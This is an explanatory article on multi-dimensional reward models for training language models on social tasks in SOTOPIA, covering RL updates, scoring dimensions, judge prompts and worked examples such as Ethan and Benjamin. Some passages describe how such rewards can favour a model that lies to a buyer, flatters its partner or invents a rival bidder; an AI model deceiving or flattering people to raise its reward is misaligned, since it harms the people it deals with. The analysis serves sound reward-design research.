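# Multi-dimensional reward models for social tasks

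## Why one score is not enough for a social task

In research on language models, a social task is a conversation in which the model pursues a goal that depends on another party, such as bargaining over a price, persuading a colleague to swap shifts, or comforting a friend. Developers can train a model for such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which they score many of its conversations and adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. A multi-dimensional reward model scores several aspects of the conversation separately, such as whether the model reached its goal and whether the other party likes it better or worse afterwards, instead of giving one overall score. Researchers test most of these designs in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which language models play characters with private goals and another model scores the result on seven dimensions.

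### How a reward changes a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning using a thermostat as an example. At first, the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. It earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and over many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. This rule for choosing an action in each situation is called the policy. When the learner is a language model, the model is the policy, the situation is the text so far, and the action is what the model writes next.

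The core of the update fits on one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model says *a* in situation *s*. The gradient term is the direction to change the parameters to make *a* more likely. Ψ is a single number for how well *a* turned out. A positive Ψ makes the model more likely to say *a* again, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely. The formula contains no correct answer for the model to copy, so the designers can convey what they want from the model only through Ψ.

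In practice Ψ is usually the reward minus a baseline, which is roughly the expected reward. Suppose a model has to hurry along a slow player in a board game. In half of its attempts it says "take your time" and earns 0, and in the other half it proposes a timer and earns 1. With the average of 0.5 as the baseline, Ψ is 0.5 for the timer and -0.5 for "take your time", so the update shifts probability towards the timer. If both remarks had earned 0.6, Ψ would be 0 for both and the model would learn nothing from the comparison.

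The social-task literature mostly uses two algorithms for this, which differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward still to come and favours actions that beat the prediction. As Lambert explains, it also clips each update so that the policy cannot change too drastically at once. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the second network, which is typically as large as the policy. Instead, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, it samples a group of outputs for the same question and calculates the baseline from their scores.

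No instrument can measure the quality of a conversation, so developers use a reward model, which takes in text and returns a number. In the classic method, they train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. For social tasks, they often prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a judge and give it a rubric, a written set of dimensions and criteria for scoring. The judge may score a whole episode, meaning one complete conversation, or a single utterance, meaning what the agent says or does in one turn (in SOTOPIA, this includes a smile or a hug). The other party, called the partner, is usually another language model during training.

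### A checkable answer and an uncheckable one

Reinforcement learning has been notably successful in mathematics and programming, where a developer can score answers without a judge, for example by checking the solution to an equation against an answer key. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that social conversation lacks this advantage in more than one way. Their paper, *SOTOPIA-RL*, is one of the main attempts to design a reward for social tasks.

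In Yu and colleagues' formal description of the environment, the agent observes the dialogue and its context, but not its partner's private goals, beliefs or emotions. The same offer can delight one buyer and insult another, and the agent has to guess from the replies which kind of buyer it has. Those replies also depend on what the agent said earlier. In the standard setup for training on human preferences, by contrast, each episode is one prompt and one answer, and the answer does not affect the next prompt.

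The quality of an utterance is also only loosely tied to the outcome. A correct solution to a mathematics problem usually needs correct steps, so a good result is decent evidence for the steps. In a negotiation, however, a misleading claim can get the negotiator a better deal. Yu and colleagues use this example to show that credit is hard to assign, but it also shows that a reward that counts only the deal will teach the model to mislead.

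Success in a social task also depends on more than one thing. Some utterances move the agent towards its goal. Others build rapport or keep the conversation going, and their benefit shows up several turns later or only in how the partner feels at the end. Unlike solving an equation, winning a negotiation can offend someone, and whether that counts as success depends on whether the two parties will need to deal with each other again.

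### Ethan, Benjamin and the slow turns

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models with PPO on a six-dimensional reward. In one example, Ethan and Benjamin are playing a board game with friends, and Benjamin's turns take so long that the others have stopped enjoying themselves. Ethan's goal is to tell him that the group needs faster play and to propose a concrete fix without offending him. GPT-5.5 plays Benjamin. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, plays Ethan twice, once before this training and once after.

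The untrained Ethan is friendly but passive. Benjamin first admits he is overthinking and asks for ten seconds, and Ethan tells him to take his time. Benjamin then sets himself a one-minute limit, and Ethan says that sounds fair and thanks him for adjusting. The rest of the conversation is encouragement.

In the other run, Benjamin again admits to overthinking and adds, "If I stall again, call a timer." The trained Ethan responds by suggesting a quick timer for the next turn. Benjamin asks for ninety seconds, and Ethan agrees on the condition of "no deep dives". Benjamin makes his move under the timer and later asks Ethan to nudge him if he drifts back into his old habit.

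A judge scored both conversations on goal and relationship. The goal score could only be 0 or 1, and the judge's instructions required a line of dialogue in which the partner confirms the goal. The relationship score ranged from −1 to 1 and measured how much Benjamin's liking for Ethan had risen or fallen. Both conversations received +0.6 on relationship, but the untrained model received 0 on goal and the trained model received 1.

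The score of zero needs some justification, because Benjamin does speed up in the untrained run. Wang and colleagues explain that this happened without Ethan, who never mentioned the group's need and proposed nothing. That fits the judge's instructions, under which an agent fails if it never brings up its goal. But the instructions also allow a success when the intended outcome has clearly been reached, so a more lenient judge could have passed him. The comparison is also not a clean test of the training, because Benjamin's opening lines differ between the runs and it was Benjamin, not the trained Ethan, who first brought up a timer. One such pair of conversations cannot establish what the training did, but it illustrates well what two scores can distinguish.

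If the reward were the relationship score alone, both conversations would earn +0.6. Neither would beat the average of the two, so this pair would not push the model from pleasant inaction towards the timer. A goal score alone would work here because it ranks the right conversation higher. This real pair is therefore evidence against rewarding only the relationship, but a different case is needed to show a problem with rewarding only the goal.

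In an invented example, Ethan snaps that Benjamin is ruining the evening for everybody, and that from now on he gets one minute or the group skips him. Benjamin mutters that one minute is fine and barely speaks for the rest of the game. A judge looking for explicit agreement gives the goal a 1, but the relationship score falls to, say, −0.6. Wang and colleagues describe a similar situation in their introduction, also invented, where a teammate has declined a favour and the agent can insist that he must help, which would probably advance the goal and damage the relationship.

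| Ethan's conduct | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model: agrees pleasantly, proposes nothing | 0 | +0.6 |
| Trained model: settles on a timer with Benjamin | 1 | +0.6 |
| Invented case: threatens to skip Benjamin's turns | 1 | −0.6 |

A goal-only reward cannot distinguish the trained model's conversation from the invented one. Because Ethan's goal already included not giving offence, a careful judge should perhaps give the invented Ethan a 0, but then a 0 could mean either that Benjamin never agreed or that he agreed and was hurt.

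### The case for separate scores

The table alone does not show that one score is too few, because a single score does not have to be a goal score. A judge could read the whole conversation and give one overall score, and a capable judge would presumably rank the trained Ethan above the other two. Justifying separate scores therefore requires showing what an overall score loses.

A single score doesn't show a developer what went wrong in a conversation. Suppose the pleasant failure and the rude success both get an overall mark of 5 out of 10. The first needs more firmness and the second more tact, but the developer can't tell that from two fives. Separate scores make the fault visible. Wang and colleagues split each dimension further, into two to four pass-or-fail criteria written for the particular turn, and count it as an advantage that a person can inspect them. This mainly helps the developer,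 though. In their training, as in that of Yu and colleagues, the separate scores are combined into one number before they reach the policy, because Ψ allows only one.

The judge may also do better with smaller questions. Yu and colleagues argue that a rubric turns one complex and noisy evaluation into several structured judgements that language models make more reliably. In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026), the judge scores the goal by restating what the agent wanted and then giving an integer from 0 to 10. To score the relationship, it describes how the two parties stood before the conversation and what changed, then gives a positive number for improvement or a negative one for harm. The relationship question is still fairly broad, since it also covers the agent's social status and reputation. Whether smaller questions make the judge more reliable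 has to be tested by experiment. Wang and colleagues state that pass-or-fail criteria are more stable than abstract numerical ratings, but their ablations (experiments that remove or replace one component at a time) don't test this, because they vary the dimensions and the weights, not the form of the question.

The benefit of separate scores that seems hardest to dispute is that they make the trade-off between getting one's way and staying on good terms explicit. Any overall score gives some weight to each. If a judge produces that score directly, the weights are hidden and may differ from one conversation to the next, whereas a formula that combines two scores has weights that anyone can read and change. Yu and colleagues suggest putting more weight on the relationship for therapeutic dialogue and more on the exchange of knowledge for tutoring.

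### The case against

Each added score can introduce more errors. Wang and colleagues ask one language model, in a single call, to write criteria for six dimensions, judge the utterance against each criterion, and propose a weight for each dimension. This requires twelve to twenty-four pass-or-fail verdicts per utterance. The designers evidently expected some of the output to be unusable, so their system filters and caps the proposed weights and uses default values when the output is degenerate. A reward based on a single goal score needs none of these safeguards. It also gives the policy fewer targets to satisfy superficially, for instance by adding a warm phrase to every turn because one criterion rewards warmth.

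Somebody must also choose the weights, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Let the reward be the goal score plus *w* times the relationship score:

$$R = \text{goal} + w \times \text{relationship}$$

The pleasant failure earns 0.6*w* and the invented rude success earns 1 − 0.6*w*. With *w* at 1/2, the rude success scores higher, 0.7 to 0.3. With *w* at 1, the pleasant failure scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4. The order changes at *w* = 5/6, and a designer can't tell from the two conversations whether *w* should be above or below that. The trained model's conversation scores highest for any positive *w*, so the weights matter only when the model doesn't manage to be both successful and pleasant, which may be most of the time in a hard negotiation.

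The two groups disagree about how much this matters. Yu and colleagues average three dimensions equally and report that other weights made little difference to performance. Wang and colleagues change the weights during a conversation, emphasising rapport early and the goal in the middle, and report that this beats fixed weights. They also weight the scores for single utterances against the score for the final outcome at 0.3 to 1, a ratio they chose by trying combinations on held-out data. Such a search requires a measure of success to maximise, so whoever picks the measure still has to choose between Ethan's goal and Benjamin's feelings.

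## The dimensions and what each one measures

Multi-dimensional rewards for social tasks usually start from the seven dimensions in *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the simulated environment. The judge scores both characters on each dimension and gives a reason for each score.

### SOTOPIA's seven dimensions

Zhou and colleagues present the seven one after another, so the grouping into gains, relationship and conduct in this table is not theirs.

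| Group | Dimension | Range | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Gains | Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the agent learned anything new and important to it |
| Gains | Material benefits | −5 to 5 | What money, goods or prospects the agent gained or lost |
| Relationship | Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the agent's ties, status or reputation improved or suffered |
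| Conduct | Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the agent gave away something it wanted to hide |
| Conduct | Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the agent broke a norm or a law |
| Conduct | Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the agent behaved naturally and in character |

Zhou and colleagues, citing the sociologist Max Weber, describe goals as the primary drivers of an agent's behaviour. The scenario supplies the goal, and its wording matters a lot. In one sale, the buyer of a phone has a target price of $454 and the seller a target of $610, so no price can satisfy both. The guidelines also let human annotators give some points for effort or partial progress. A yes-or-no goal score, like the one on which the untrained Ethan failed, can't give partial credit.

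Knowledge measures only what the agent itself learns. It is based on the idea that curiosity is a basic human motive, for which the paper cites Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation and Steven Reiss's list of sixteen basic desires. In a sample annotation, a car buyer learns the car's mileage, condition and recent maintenance, and the annotator gives him a 10. According to the guidelines, this is too generous because the information matters to him but is not important enough for the top score.

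The material benefits dimension comes from game theory and covers both short-term gains, such as money or food, and long-term ones, such as job security. The original range is −5 to 5, which Yu and colleagues also give their annotators. A table that lists the range as 0 to 10 departs from the original, and that scale has no negative scores for losses. Under the guidelines, a free pizza is worth 1 point. Health doesn't count, so an annotator was wrong to give a man 4 points because he would get medical attention, when the only material change was that he now owed money for an ambulance. In sales, this dimension overlaps with goal completion because a good price raises both scores.

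For the relationship dimension, Zhou and colleagues cite Maslow on the need to belong and the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole on prosocial behaviour. In the annotators' guidelines, the scale runs from −5, which means that the two will never talk again, to 5, which means something like strangers becoming best friends. Simply reaching an agreement earns 0 or 1.

The scales for secret and social rules stop at zero because Zhou and colleagues regard keeping secrets and following rules as a baseline for any agent. They argue from game theory that leaking a secret usually has a downside, citing work on a computer program that plays Texas hold'em. The comparison doesn't fit friendship perfectly, because a hidden card is useful only while it stays hidden, whereas telling a friend a secret can build trust, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Any such benefit has to be scored under relationship.

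The social rules dimension covers both manners, such as not speaking loudly in a library, and the law. A felony scores −10, while impoliteness lowers the score only slightly. This is the only dimension whose definition in the paper cites no theory.

Unlike the other dimensions, believability is closer to a measure of acting than of social success. It comes from research on simulated characters. The judge checks whether the agent confuses its own identity, repeats words for no reason, is too polite for the context, or acts against its personality. Only half of these checks would be needed for an assistant with no character to play.

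The cited theories make it plausible that people care about these things, but they don't show that an eleven-point scale can measure them or that seven dimensions are enough. Two omissions seem important. Honesty has no dimension of its own and counts only as one of the many rules an agent might break. The partner's welfare also has no dimension. The partner's gains and losses appear in the partner's own seven scores, so a reward built only from the agent's scores leaves them out, except where they affect the relationship.

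### Donovan, Noah and the boba tea

Yu and colleagues show their human annotators a complete example. Donovan wants to persuade his friend Noah to watch a comedy, but Noah would prefer something else. Donovan makes his case, adapts it to Noah's replies and offers to buy him a boba tea. Noah agrees. Donovan's secret is that he released classified government information online.

| Dimension | Donovan's score | Reason, in short |
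|---|---|---|
| Believability | 9 | He responds naturally to what Noah says |
| Relationship | 3 | The respectful compromise and the tea strengthen the friendship |
| Knowledge | 2 | He doesn't appear to learn anything new |
| Secret | 0 | He gives no hint of it |
| Social rules | 0 | He breaks none |
| Material benefits | −1 | He has to pay for the tea |
| Goal completion | 9 | He gets Noah to watch the comedy |

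SOTOPIA's overall score is the plain mean of the seven:

$$\frac{9+3+2+0+0-1+9}{7} = \frac{22}{7} \approx 3.1$$

A mean of 3.1 is hard to interpret without knowing that possible means range from −30/7 (about −4.3) to 40/7 (about 5.7). Although Donovan got his film, kept his secret and pleased his friend, 18 of his 22 points come from goal completion and believability.

Two of the scores look too high by SOTOPIA's own guidelines. An agent that learns nothing should get 0 for knowledge, not 2, and agreeing on a film would normally earn 0 or 1 for relationship, not 3. With a 0 and a 1, the mean falls by just over half a point to 18/7, or about 2.6. That drop is close to the 0.64 gain in the mean that Yu and colleagues' training produced on the harder scenarios. A judge that is equally generous to every model would not distort such a comparison, but its absolute scores would still be unreliable.

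The seven scores are not independent. Donovan loses a point for material benefits because of the tea, and the annotator also cites it as a reason for the relationship and goal completion scores.

Very different scores can also produce the same mean. Suppose Donovan learns much more from Noah and scores 9 on knowledge, but in return tells him about the classified information and scores −7 on secret. The total is still 22, so the mean stays the same.

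The mean score also rose during training while the secret score fell. Yu and colleagues first trained their model to imitate conversations by GPT-4o, after which it averaged 3.55 over all 90 scenarios and scored −0.09 on secret. After reinforcement learning, the mean was 3.94 and the secret score was −0.61. The drop of about half a point on secret lowered the mean of the seven dimensions by only 0.07, and improvements on other dimensions more than made up for it.

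Every range spans ten points, but the plain mean still gives complete success at the goal twice the weight of a destroyed relationship. Compared with a conversation in which nothing happens, the first adds 10 points to the total and the second subtracts 5. An agent that gets everything it wanted from a partner who never speaks to it again is therefore 5 points up, or 0.7 on the mean, before any deduction for broken rules. This weighting comes from what each end of a scale stands for, so moving the zero wouldn't change it. If relationship ran from 0 to 10, with 5 for no change, destroying the relationship would still subtract 5.

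A dimension also has little influence if its scores hardly vary. Of the four models in the original tests, GPT-4 did best and MPT-30b-chat, an openly available model, did worst. Their scores on the seven dimensions add up to 23.17 and 13.08, a gap of 10.09 points. Goal completion (3.52 points) and believability (3.11 points) account for about two thirds of that gap. Secret and social rules have a combined nominal weight of two sevenths of the overall score, but together they contribute only −0.05 points. Either the models rarely revealed secrets or broke social rules, or the judge, which was also GPT-4, rarely detected it when they did.

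### Scoring an utterance instead of a conversation

A judge who reads a whole episode knows how it ended, but after a single utterance the two parties may not yet have agreed on a final price or settled how they feel about each other. The goal and relationship dimensions therefore have to measure something slightly different when the judge scores a single utterance.

Wang and colleagues wrote a new list of dimensions for SocialRL. Two of them concern goals. One is goal advancement, for which they cite Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting theory. The other is strategic positioning, which draws on Kathy Kellermann and Charles Berger's research on strategy in communication. Strategic positioning presumably allows credit for a remark that prepares for a request without yet making it.

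The relationship side consists of relational attunement, based on Laura Stafford and Daniel Canary's work on how couples maintain their relationships, and persona consistency, based on Erving Goffman's account of how people present themselves to others. The last two dimensions, contextual coherence and turn quality, are treated as conditions for success on either side. Contextual coherence draws on Paul Grice's work on relevance in conversation, and turn quality draws on work by the conversation analysts Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson on how speakers take turns.

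Unlike SOTOPIA, this list spreads believability over several dimensions and has no separate dimension for knowledge, money, secrets or rules. Leaving out knowledge and money is reasonable when scoring single utterances, since one remark is rarely enough to tell what an agent has learned or earned. The same reason doesn't justify leaving out secrets, because a leak usually happens in one utterance, where a judge could spot it more easily than in a summary of twenty turns.

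SocialRL also changes the scale, scoring each dimension from 0 to 1 as the share of its pass-or-fail criteria that the utterance meets. With three criteria, for example, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. SOTOPIA's annotators can deduct one point for rudeness and ten for a felony, whereas in SocialRL an utterance loses the same amount however badly it fails a criterion.

Yu and colleagues keep SOTOPIA's definitions, but their judge reads the finished conversation and rates how much each utterance contributed to a dimension such as the relationship. The judge is told to consider how critical the utterance was and ignore how good it was, on a scale from 0 for no impact to 3 for significant impact. The description of the relationship dimension, however, also assigns low scores to harm. In a conversation that ended well, a hurtful remark and an irrelevant one can therefore both score 0,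 which loses the distinction the original scale made by giving harm a negative score.

A third approach is to measure change. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, have a judge estimate goal completion from 0 to 10 before and after each response. (They are a different group from the one behind SocialRL.) If *s* is the score before the response and *g* is the change, the reward is

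$$r = \frac{\hat g + 1}{2}, \qquad \hat g = \begin{cases} g/(10-s) & \text{if } g \ge 0 \\ g/s & \text{if } g < 0 \end{cases}$$

The formula divides an improvement by the distance between the starting score and the maximum of 10. A response that raises the score from 2 to 4 covers a quarter of that distance and earns 0.625, while one that raises it from 6 to 8 covers half and earns 0.75. A fall from 8 to 6 earns 0.375. A response that leaves the score unchanged earns 0.5, so small talk that helps five turns later also earns 0.5 unless the judge already scores it as progress.

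### Hard cases

A seller falsely tells a buyer that a car has never been in an accident, and the buyer pays full price. On SOTOPIA's scales, the seller does well on goal completion and material benefits. The relationship score doesn't suffer, because the buyer leaves happy. The secret score stays at 0, the best possible score, because the seller kept the accident hidden.

Only the social rules score can count against a seller who lies about a car, and the guidelines for it are fairly mild. Under them, it is a mistake to give −8 to a man who took more than his fair share when dividing up possessions. Suppose the lie lowers the seller's social rules score by 4 points but raises his goal completion from 5 to 9 and his material benefits from 1 to 3. His total is then 2 points higher than if he had been honest. The judge must also notice the lie to penalize it. SOTOPIA's human annotators see both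 characters' goals and backgrounds, but the car's history may not appear in either.

None of SocialRL's six dimensions is specifically about honesty, though one of the criteria for an utterance could concern it.

A refusal that protects someone has the opposite problem, because it can score too low. Suppose a woman who has been drinking asks a friend for her car keys, and he says no. If she is still angry when the episode ends, his relationship score falls, even if she would have thanked him the next morning. He gets 0 for social rules, the same as for small talk, because the judge can only deduct points on that scale. Her safety doesn't count as a material benefit. He scores well only if his assigned goal was to stop her. The mean may still favour the refusal if the judge would deduct enough for handing over the keys, but that deduction has to outweigh the effect of all the other dimensions.

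The relationship score can reward flattery because it measures whether the relationship improved, and flattery often improves it. The guidelines limit this somewhat, since a compliment does far less than turn strangers into best friends. But if Donovan can get a 3 for a polite compromise over a film, a skilful flatterer might get a 3 too. The other safeguard is the believability score, for which the judge checks for excessive politeness. Yu and colleagues leave believability out of their training reward, so their policy is not directly penalised for excessive flattery.

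A confession can raise the relationship score while lowering the secret score. In one of SOTOPIA's sample annotations, Eli admits a secret affair and affirms honesty in the relationship. The guidelines present the annotator's explanation that this affected the relationship positively as a good one. The same admission counts as a leak on the secret dimension. Since the relationship dimension can add at most 5 points and a critical leak can subtract 10, Eli's confession may lower the mean score even if it earns the full 5 points for relationship.

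Zhou and colleagues also describe a conversation between two inmates, one of whom is trying to persuade the other to confess to a crime. The model playing the persuader begins by revealing that she once covered up a crime for her brother. The researchers cite this as an example of a model giving away its character's secret too easily. It could also be a sensible attempt to win trust by confiding first, although the other inmate still refuses to confess.

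### What the training rewards keep and drop

The three rewards from 2025 and 2026 all use SOTOPIA, but they differ in the dimensions on which they score an utterance. The table compares these dimensions.

| Aspect | Yu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues (SocialRL) | Wang, Chong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Goal completion | Goal advancement | Change in goal completion |
| Relationship | Relationship | Relational attunement | None |
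| Knowledge | Knowledge | None | None |
| Material benefits | None | None | None |
| Secrets and rules | None | None | None |
| Strategy | None | Strategic positioning | Adherence to the agent's own strategy |
| Character and wording | None | Persona consistency, contextual coherence, turn quality | Non-repetition |

None of the three has a dimension for secrets or rules, which SOTOPIA treats as a baseline. Yu and colleagues kept relationship and knowledge because these helped the model reach its goals, and left out believability because adding it made performance much worse. That is a reasonable way to raise a goal score, but it treats the relationship as a means to the goal. A designer who cares about the partner for the partner's own sake would need a different test for choosing dimensions.

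Yu and colleagues suggest stressing knowledge for tutoring, but SOTOPIA's knowledge score measures what the agent learns. A tutor trained to maximise it could raise its score by questioning a pupil, which may well be good teaching, but would get no direct credit when the pupil understood something. A tutoring rubric would therefore need a score for the pupil's learning. Yu and colleagues are also not quite consistent in what they count as knowledge. In a case study, Naomi wants to share the only blanket on a cold camping trip, and they count it as knowledge when she offers information about how she can keep warm, although she is giving information rather than acquiring it.

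Emotional support has the same gap. In another of their conversations, Giselle comes to a support group with social anxiety, and Micah's goal is to guide Giselle without overwhelming them with information. Micah suggests starting with small steps, such as giving a short presentation to a friend, and recommends breathing exercises. No dimension records whether Giselle feels less anxious afterwards. Micah's goal score comes closest, but only because the goal in this scenario happens to include consideration for Giselle. Putting more weight on the relationship dimension would favour a supporter whom Giselle likes, and Giselle might like one who never asks them to try anything uncomfortable.

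For negotiation, Wang, Chong and colleagues do not score the relationship. They object to rewarding every utterance by the same overall goal, because each turn has its own objective. Their agent writes a strategy before each response, following the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory in which people act on intentions they have already formed. One judge estimates progress towards the goal, and another scores from 1 to 5 how closely the response follows the strategy. Training uses the second score when the first barely differs between alternative responses.

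The third measure, non-repetition, is calculated without a judge. It is 1 minus the overlap in word pairs between an agent's response and its previous one, so an agent that repeats itself word for word gets 0.

The value of rewarding adherence to a strategy depends on the strategy. An agent that plans to invent a rival bidder and does so convincingly can earn full marks. A separate reward assesses how far the strategy is likely to advance the goal and whether it is complete, but its stated criteria don't include fairness to the other side. Ignoring the relationship may do the agent little harm in a one-off sale between strangers, but SOTOPIA's scenarios also pair friends, relatives and romantic partners, who have to get along after the negotiation.

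## How a judge turns a rubric into scores

A conversation's score depends on how the dimension is defined, what the judge reads, and which answers the judge can give. For the goal dimension, SOTOPIA's judge can choose from eleven answers and SocialRL's from two. SocialRL has a separate format for scoring single utterances.

| Format | What the judge reads | What it writes, in order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
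| SOTOPIA | Whole conversation, goals, profiles | Reasoning, score | Whole number on each of seven scales |
| SocialRL, goal | Whole conversation, agent's goal | Analysis, score | 0 or 1 |
| SocialRL, relationship | Whole conversation, scenario, profiles | Reason, score | −1 to 1 |
| SocialRL, utterance | Conversation up to the reply, scenario, profiles, agent's goal | Weights, overall assessment, criteria with verdicts and reasons | Share of criteria passed |

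### Reasoning followed by a whole number

SOTOPIA's judge writes out its reasoning before each score. For the secret dimension, Zhou and colleagues instruct it to identify what the character wants to hide, analyse whether the character revealed any of it, and then give a whole number from −10 to 0. In Donovan's case, it would name the classified information, find no hint of it in the talk about films, and return 0.

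The order of the reasoning and the score matters because a language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Putting the reasoning first lets it influence the score instead of only justifying it afterwards. Zhou and colleagues also set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0 so that the same conversation gets about the same score each time.

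However, the prompt barely defines what the scores mean. The goal prompt defines 0 as minimal achievement and 10 as complete achievement, but the judge has to decide what a 6 means. Human annotators get more help from sample ratings with corrections. In Yu and colleagues' samples, for instance, a single repeated remark does not justify a believability score of 1, and a lapse in logic should lower the score by at most 4 points. The GPT-4 prompts that Zhou and colleagues publish contain no such samples.

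Different judges seem to use the same scale differently. Yu and colleagues had five language models score the same kinds of agent on the harder scenarios. An agent trained only by imitation received a goal score of 6.06 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.19 from Qwen2.5-72B. That 1.13-point gap is slightly larger than the 1.05-point gain from reinforcement learning when GPT-4o was the judge. All five judges still ranked the agents in the same order, so the scores are more useful for comparing agents under one judge than as absolute marks.

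*Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* contains a more extreme case. Its judge, DeepSeek-v4-pro, gives Yu and colleagues' published model an average goal score of 4.79 over SOTOPIA's 90 scenarios. Yu and colleagues, with GPT-4o as the judge, report 8.3 to 8.6 depending on the partner. The partner was also different, and probably weaker, so the judge can't account for the whole drop. Still, comparing the two papers' goal scores directly would be badly misleading.

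### An audit at the end of the conversation

SocialRL's goal judge receives the agent's name and goal and the dialogue, but not the scenario or the profiles. A score of 1 requires a confirming line. In Ethan's successful run, Benjamin's "Totally fair. Give me, say, ninety seconds" would qualify. The judge then checks that the agreement is final. Wang and colleagues' instructions count both a soft refusal and "That sounds nice" with no concrete follow-up as failures.

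Asking for a quotation makes it harder for the judge to mistake a pleasant mood for an agreement. A program could also search the transcript for the quoted line to catch invented evidence. But SocialRL's output format has no separate field for the quotation, only a free-text analysis, so the program would first have to extract it.

The audit works well for goals that a partner can explicitly agree to. It works much less well for a goal like keeping a surprise party secret, because success means the partner never mentions the party. Prices are also hard to audit. In SOTOPIA's sales scenarios, the buyer has a target price, earns a bonus for paying less and incurs a penalty for paying significantly more. If the target is $454 and the two agree on $480, the seller has confirmed a deal, but the goal doesn't include a cut-off for deciding whether the buyer succeeded. A judge with a 0-to-10 scale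 could give partial credit, such as a 7. Wang and colleagues report goal scores on this scale when they test on SOTOPIA's original scenarios.

The relationship judge writes a reason before giving its score. On its scale from −1 to 1, moderate improvement with clear signals gets 0.3 to 0.7. If the dialogue is too short or ambiguous, the judge should give a score near 0. It must also ignore whether the partner achieved its goal, so the score is still positive when the partner loses a negotiation but comes to respect the agent.

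This score covers only the partner's side, so it doesn't change if Ethan goes home resenting the ninety seconds he agreed to. SOTOPIA's relationship dimension is broader, but the narrower score seems sensible for a training reward because an agent can't raise it just by declaring its own affection. A more serious limitation is that 0 can mean either no change or mixed signals that cancel out. If Benjamin is hurt halfway through but laughing by the end, the score can be the same as if he had felt nothing.

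### Criteria written for a single utterance

In SocialRL, a different judge model sets the process reward, which is the reward for single utterances. The judge writes two to four criteria for each dimension and applies them without seeing what happens next. Wang and colleagues forbid stock criteria and vague ones such as "is appropriate". For each criterion, the judge gives a 1 or a 0 and a one-sentence reason.

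After Benjamin invites the others to call a timer, the trained Ethan replies, "Let's set a quick timer for your next turn to keep things moving!" For goal advancement, the judge might write the following criteria, which are invented for this example.

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ethan proposes a concrete way to speed up play | 1 |
| The proposal applies from Benjamin's next turn | 1 |
| Ethan makes clear that the whole group wants faster play | 0 |

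$$r = \frac{1+1+0}{3} \approx 0.67$$

Ethan talks about keeping things moving, but doesn't mention his bored friends.

The score also depends on how many criteria the judge writes. The same reply would get 0.5 if the judge wrote only the first and third criteria, and 0.75 if the judge wrote all three plus a fourth that the reply passed. One failure can lower the dimension's score by 0.25 to 0.5, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the reply. Requiring the same number of criteria every time would fix this.

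The order of the output is odd, too. The judge gives each verdict before its reason, whereas both of SocialRL's end-of-conversation judges write their reasons first. It also gives a brief overall assessment of the reply before writing any criteria, so if it calls the reply warm but evasive, those words are in its context for every verdict. Putting the reasons before the verdicts and the overall assessment at the end would have no drawback. The order would matter less if the judge model reasoned privately before writing its answer.

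### Six scores or one impression

Human raters tend to let their general impression of a person colour their ratings of separate qualities, which is called the halo effect. A judge that scores every dimension in one call might do the same. If it did, the six scores could amount to one overall score repeated six times, and the case for separate scores would be much weaker.

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose each pass-or-fail verdict is wrong one time in ten, which gives its error a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of *n* verdicts then has an error with standard deviation

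$$0.3\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. For three criteria with unrelated errors (ρ = 0), this comes to 0.17, so asking several questions has removed a good part of the noise. If one mistaken impression causes all the errors (ρ = 1), it stays at 0.3 and the extra questions have achieved nothing.

Scoring each dimension in a separate call should reduce the risk, because the judge can't see what it wrote about the others. Yu and colleagues' design suits this, since they apply the same attribution procedure to each dimension. The drawback is the number of calls. Wang and colleagues sample 1,060 conversations in each of 100 training rounds, and the conversations they had people check contained about five scored utterances each. At that rate, the whole training would take about 530,000 calls with one call per utterance, or about 3.2 million with a separate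 call for each dimension of each utterance.

Wang and colleagues try to keep the dimensions apart through wording instead. In their prompt, they tell the judge not to confuse the partner's approval with progress towards the goal, and to judge persona consistency independently of that progress. But some of the definitions overlap, since strategic positioning includes choosing a sensible next move and turn quality includes not stalling needlessly. The untrained Ethan's "take your time" could lose marks on both, and on goal advancement, for one fault, even if each dimension were scored in a separate call.

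There is some indirect but reasonable evidence that the six scores reflect more than one overall impression. When Wang and colleagues removed relational attunement from the reward, the relationship result fell from 0.516 to 0.401, while goal success fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Removing goal advancement lowered goal success by 8 points and the relationship result by much less. If all six scores had carried the same information, dropping any one of them should have made little difference.

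Yu and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Training on the relationship score alone also raised the goal score on the harder scenarios, from 6.76 to 7.24, and the knowledge score from 3.37 to 4.92. They conclude that the objectives are correlated, which is plausible, as friendly partners probably agree more readily and reveal more. But a judge that gives friendly agents higher scores on every dimension would produce a similar pattern. However, the material benefits score hardly moved, and such a judge should have raised it too.

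A direct test would be to add one insult to an otherwise unchanged conversation and see which scores change when the judge rates the dimensions together and when it rates them separately. Neither group reports such a test.

### Coarse and fine scales

A fine scale helps only if the judge can reliably tell neighbouring values apart, and people seem to struggle to do that with eleven values. Zhou and colleagues collected human ratings on eleven-point scales but merged them into five bins before calculating their main measure of agreement, which was still only moderate.

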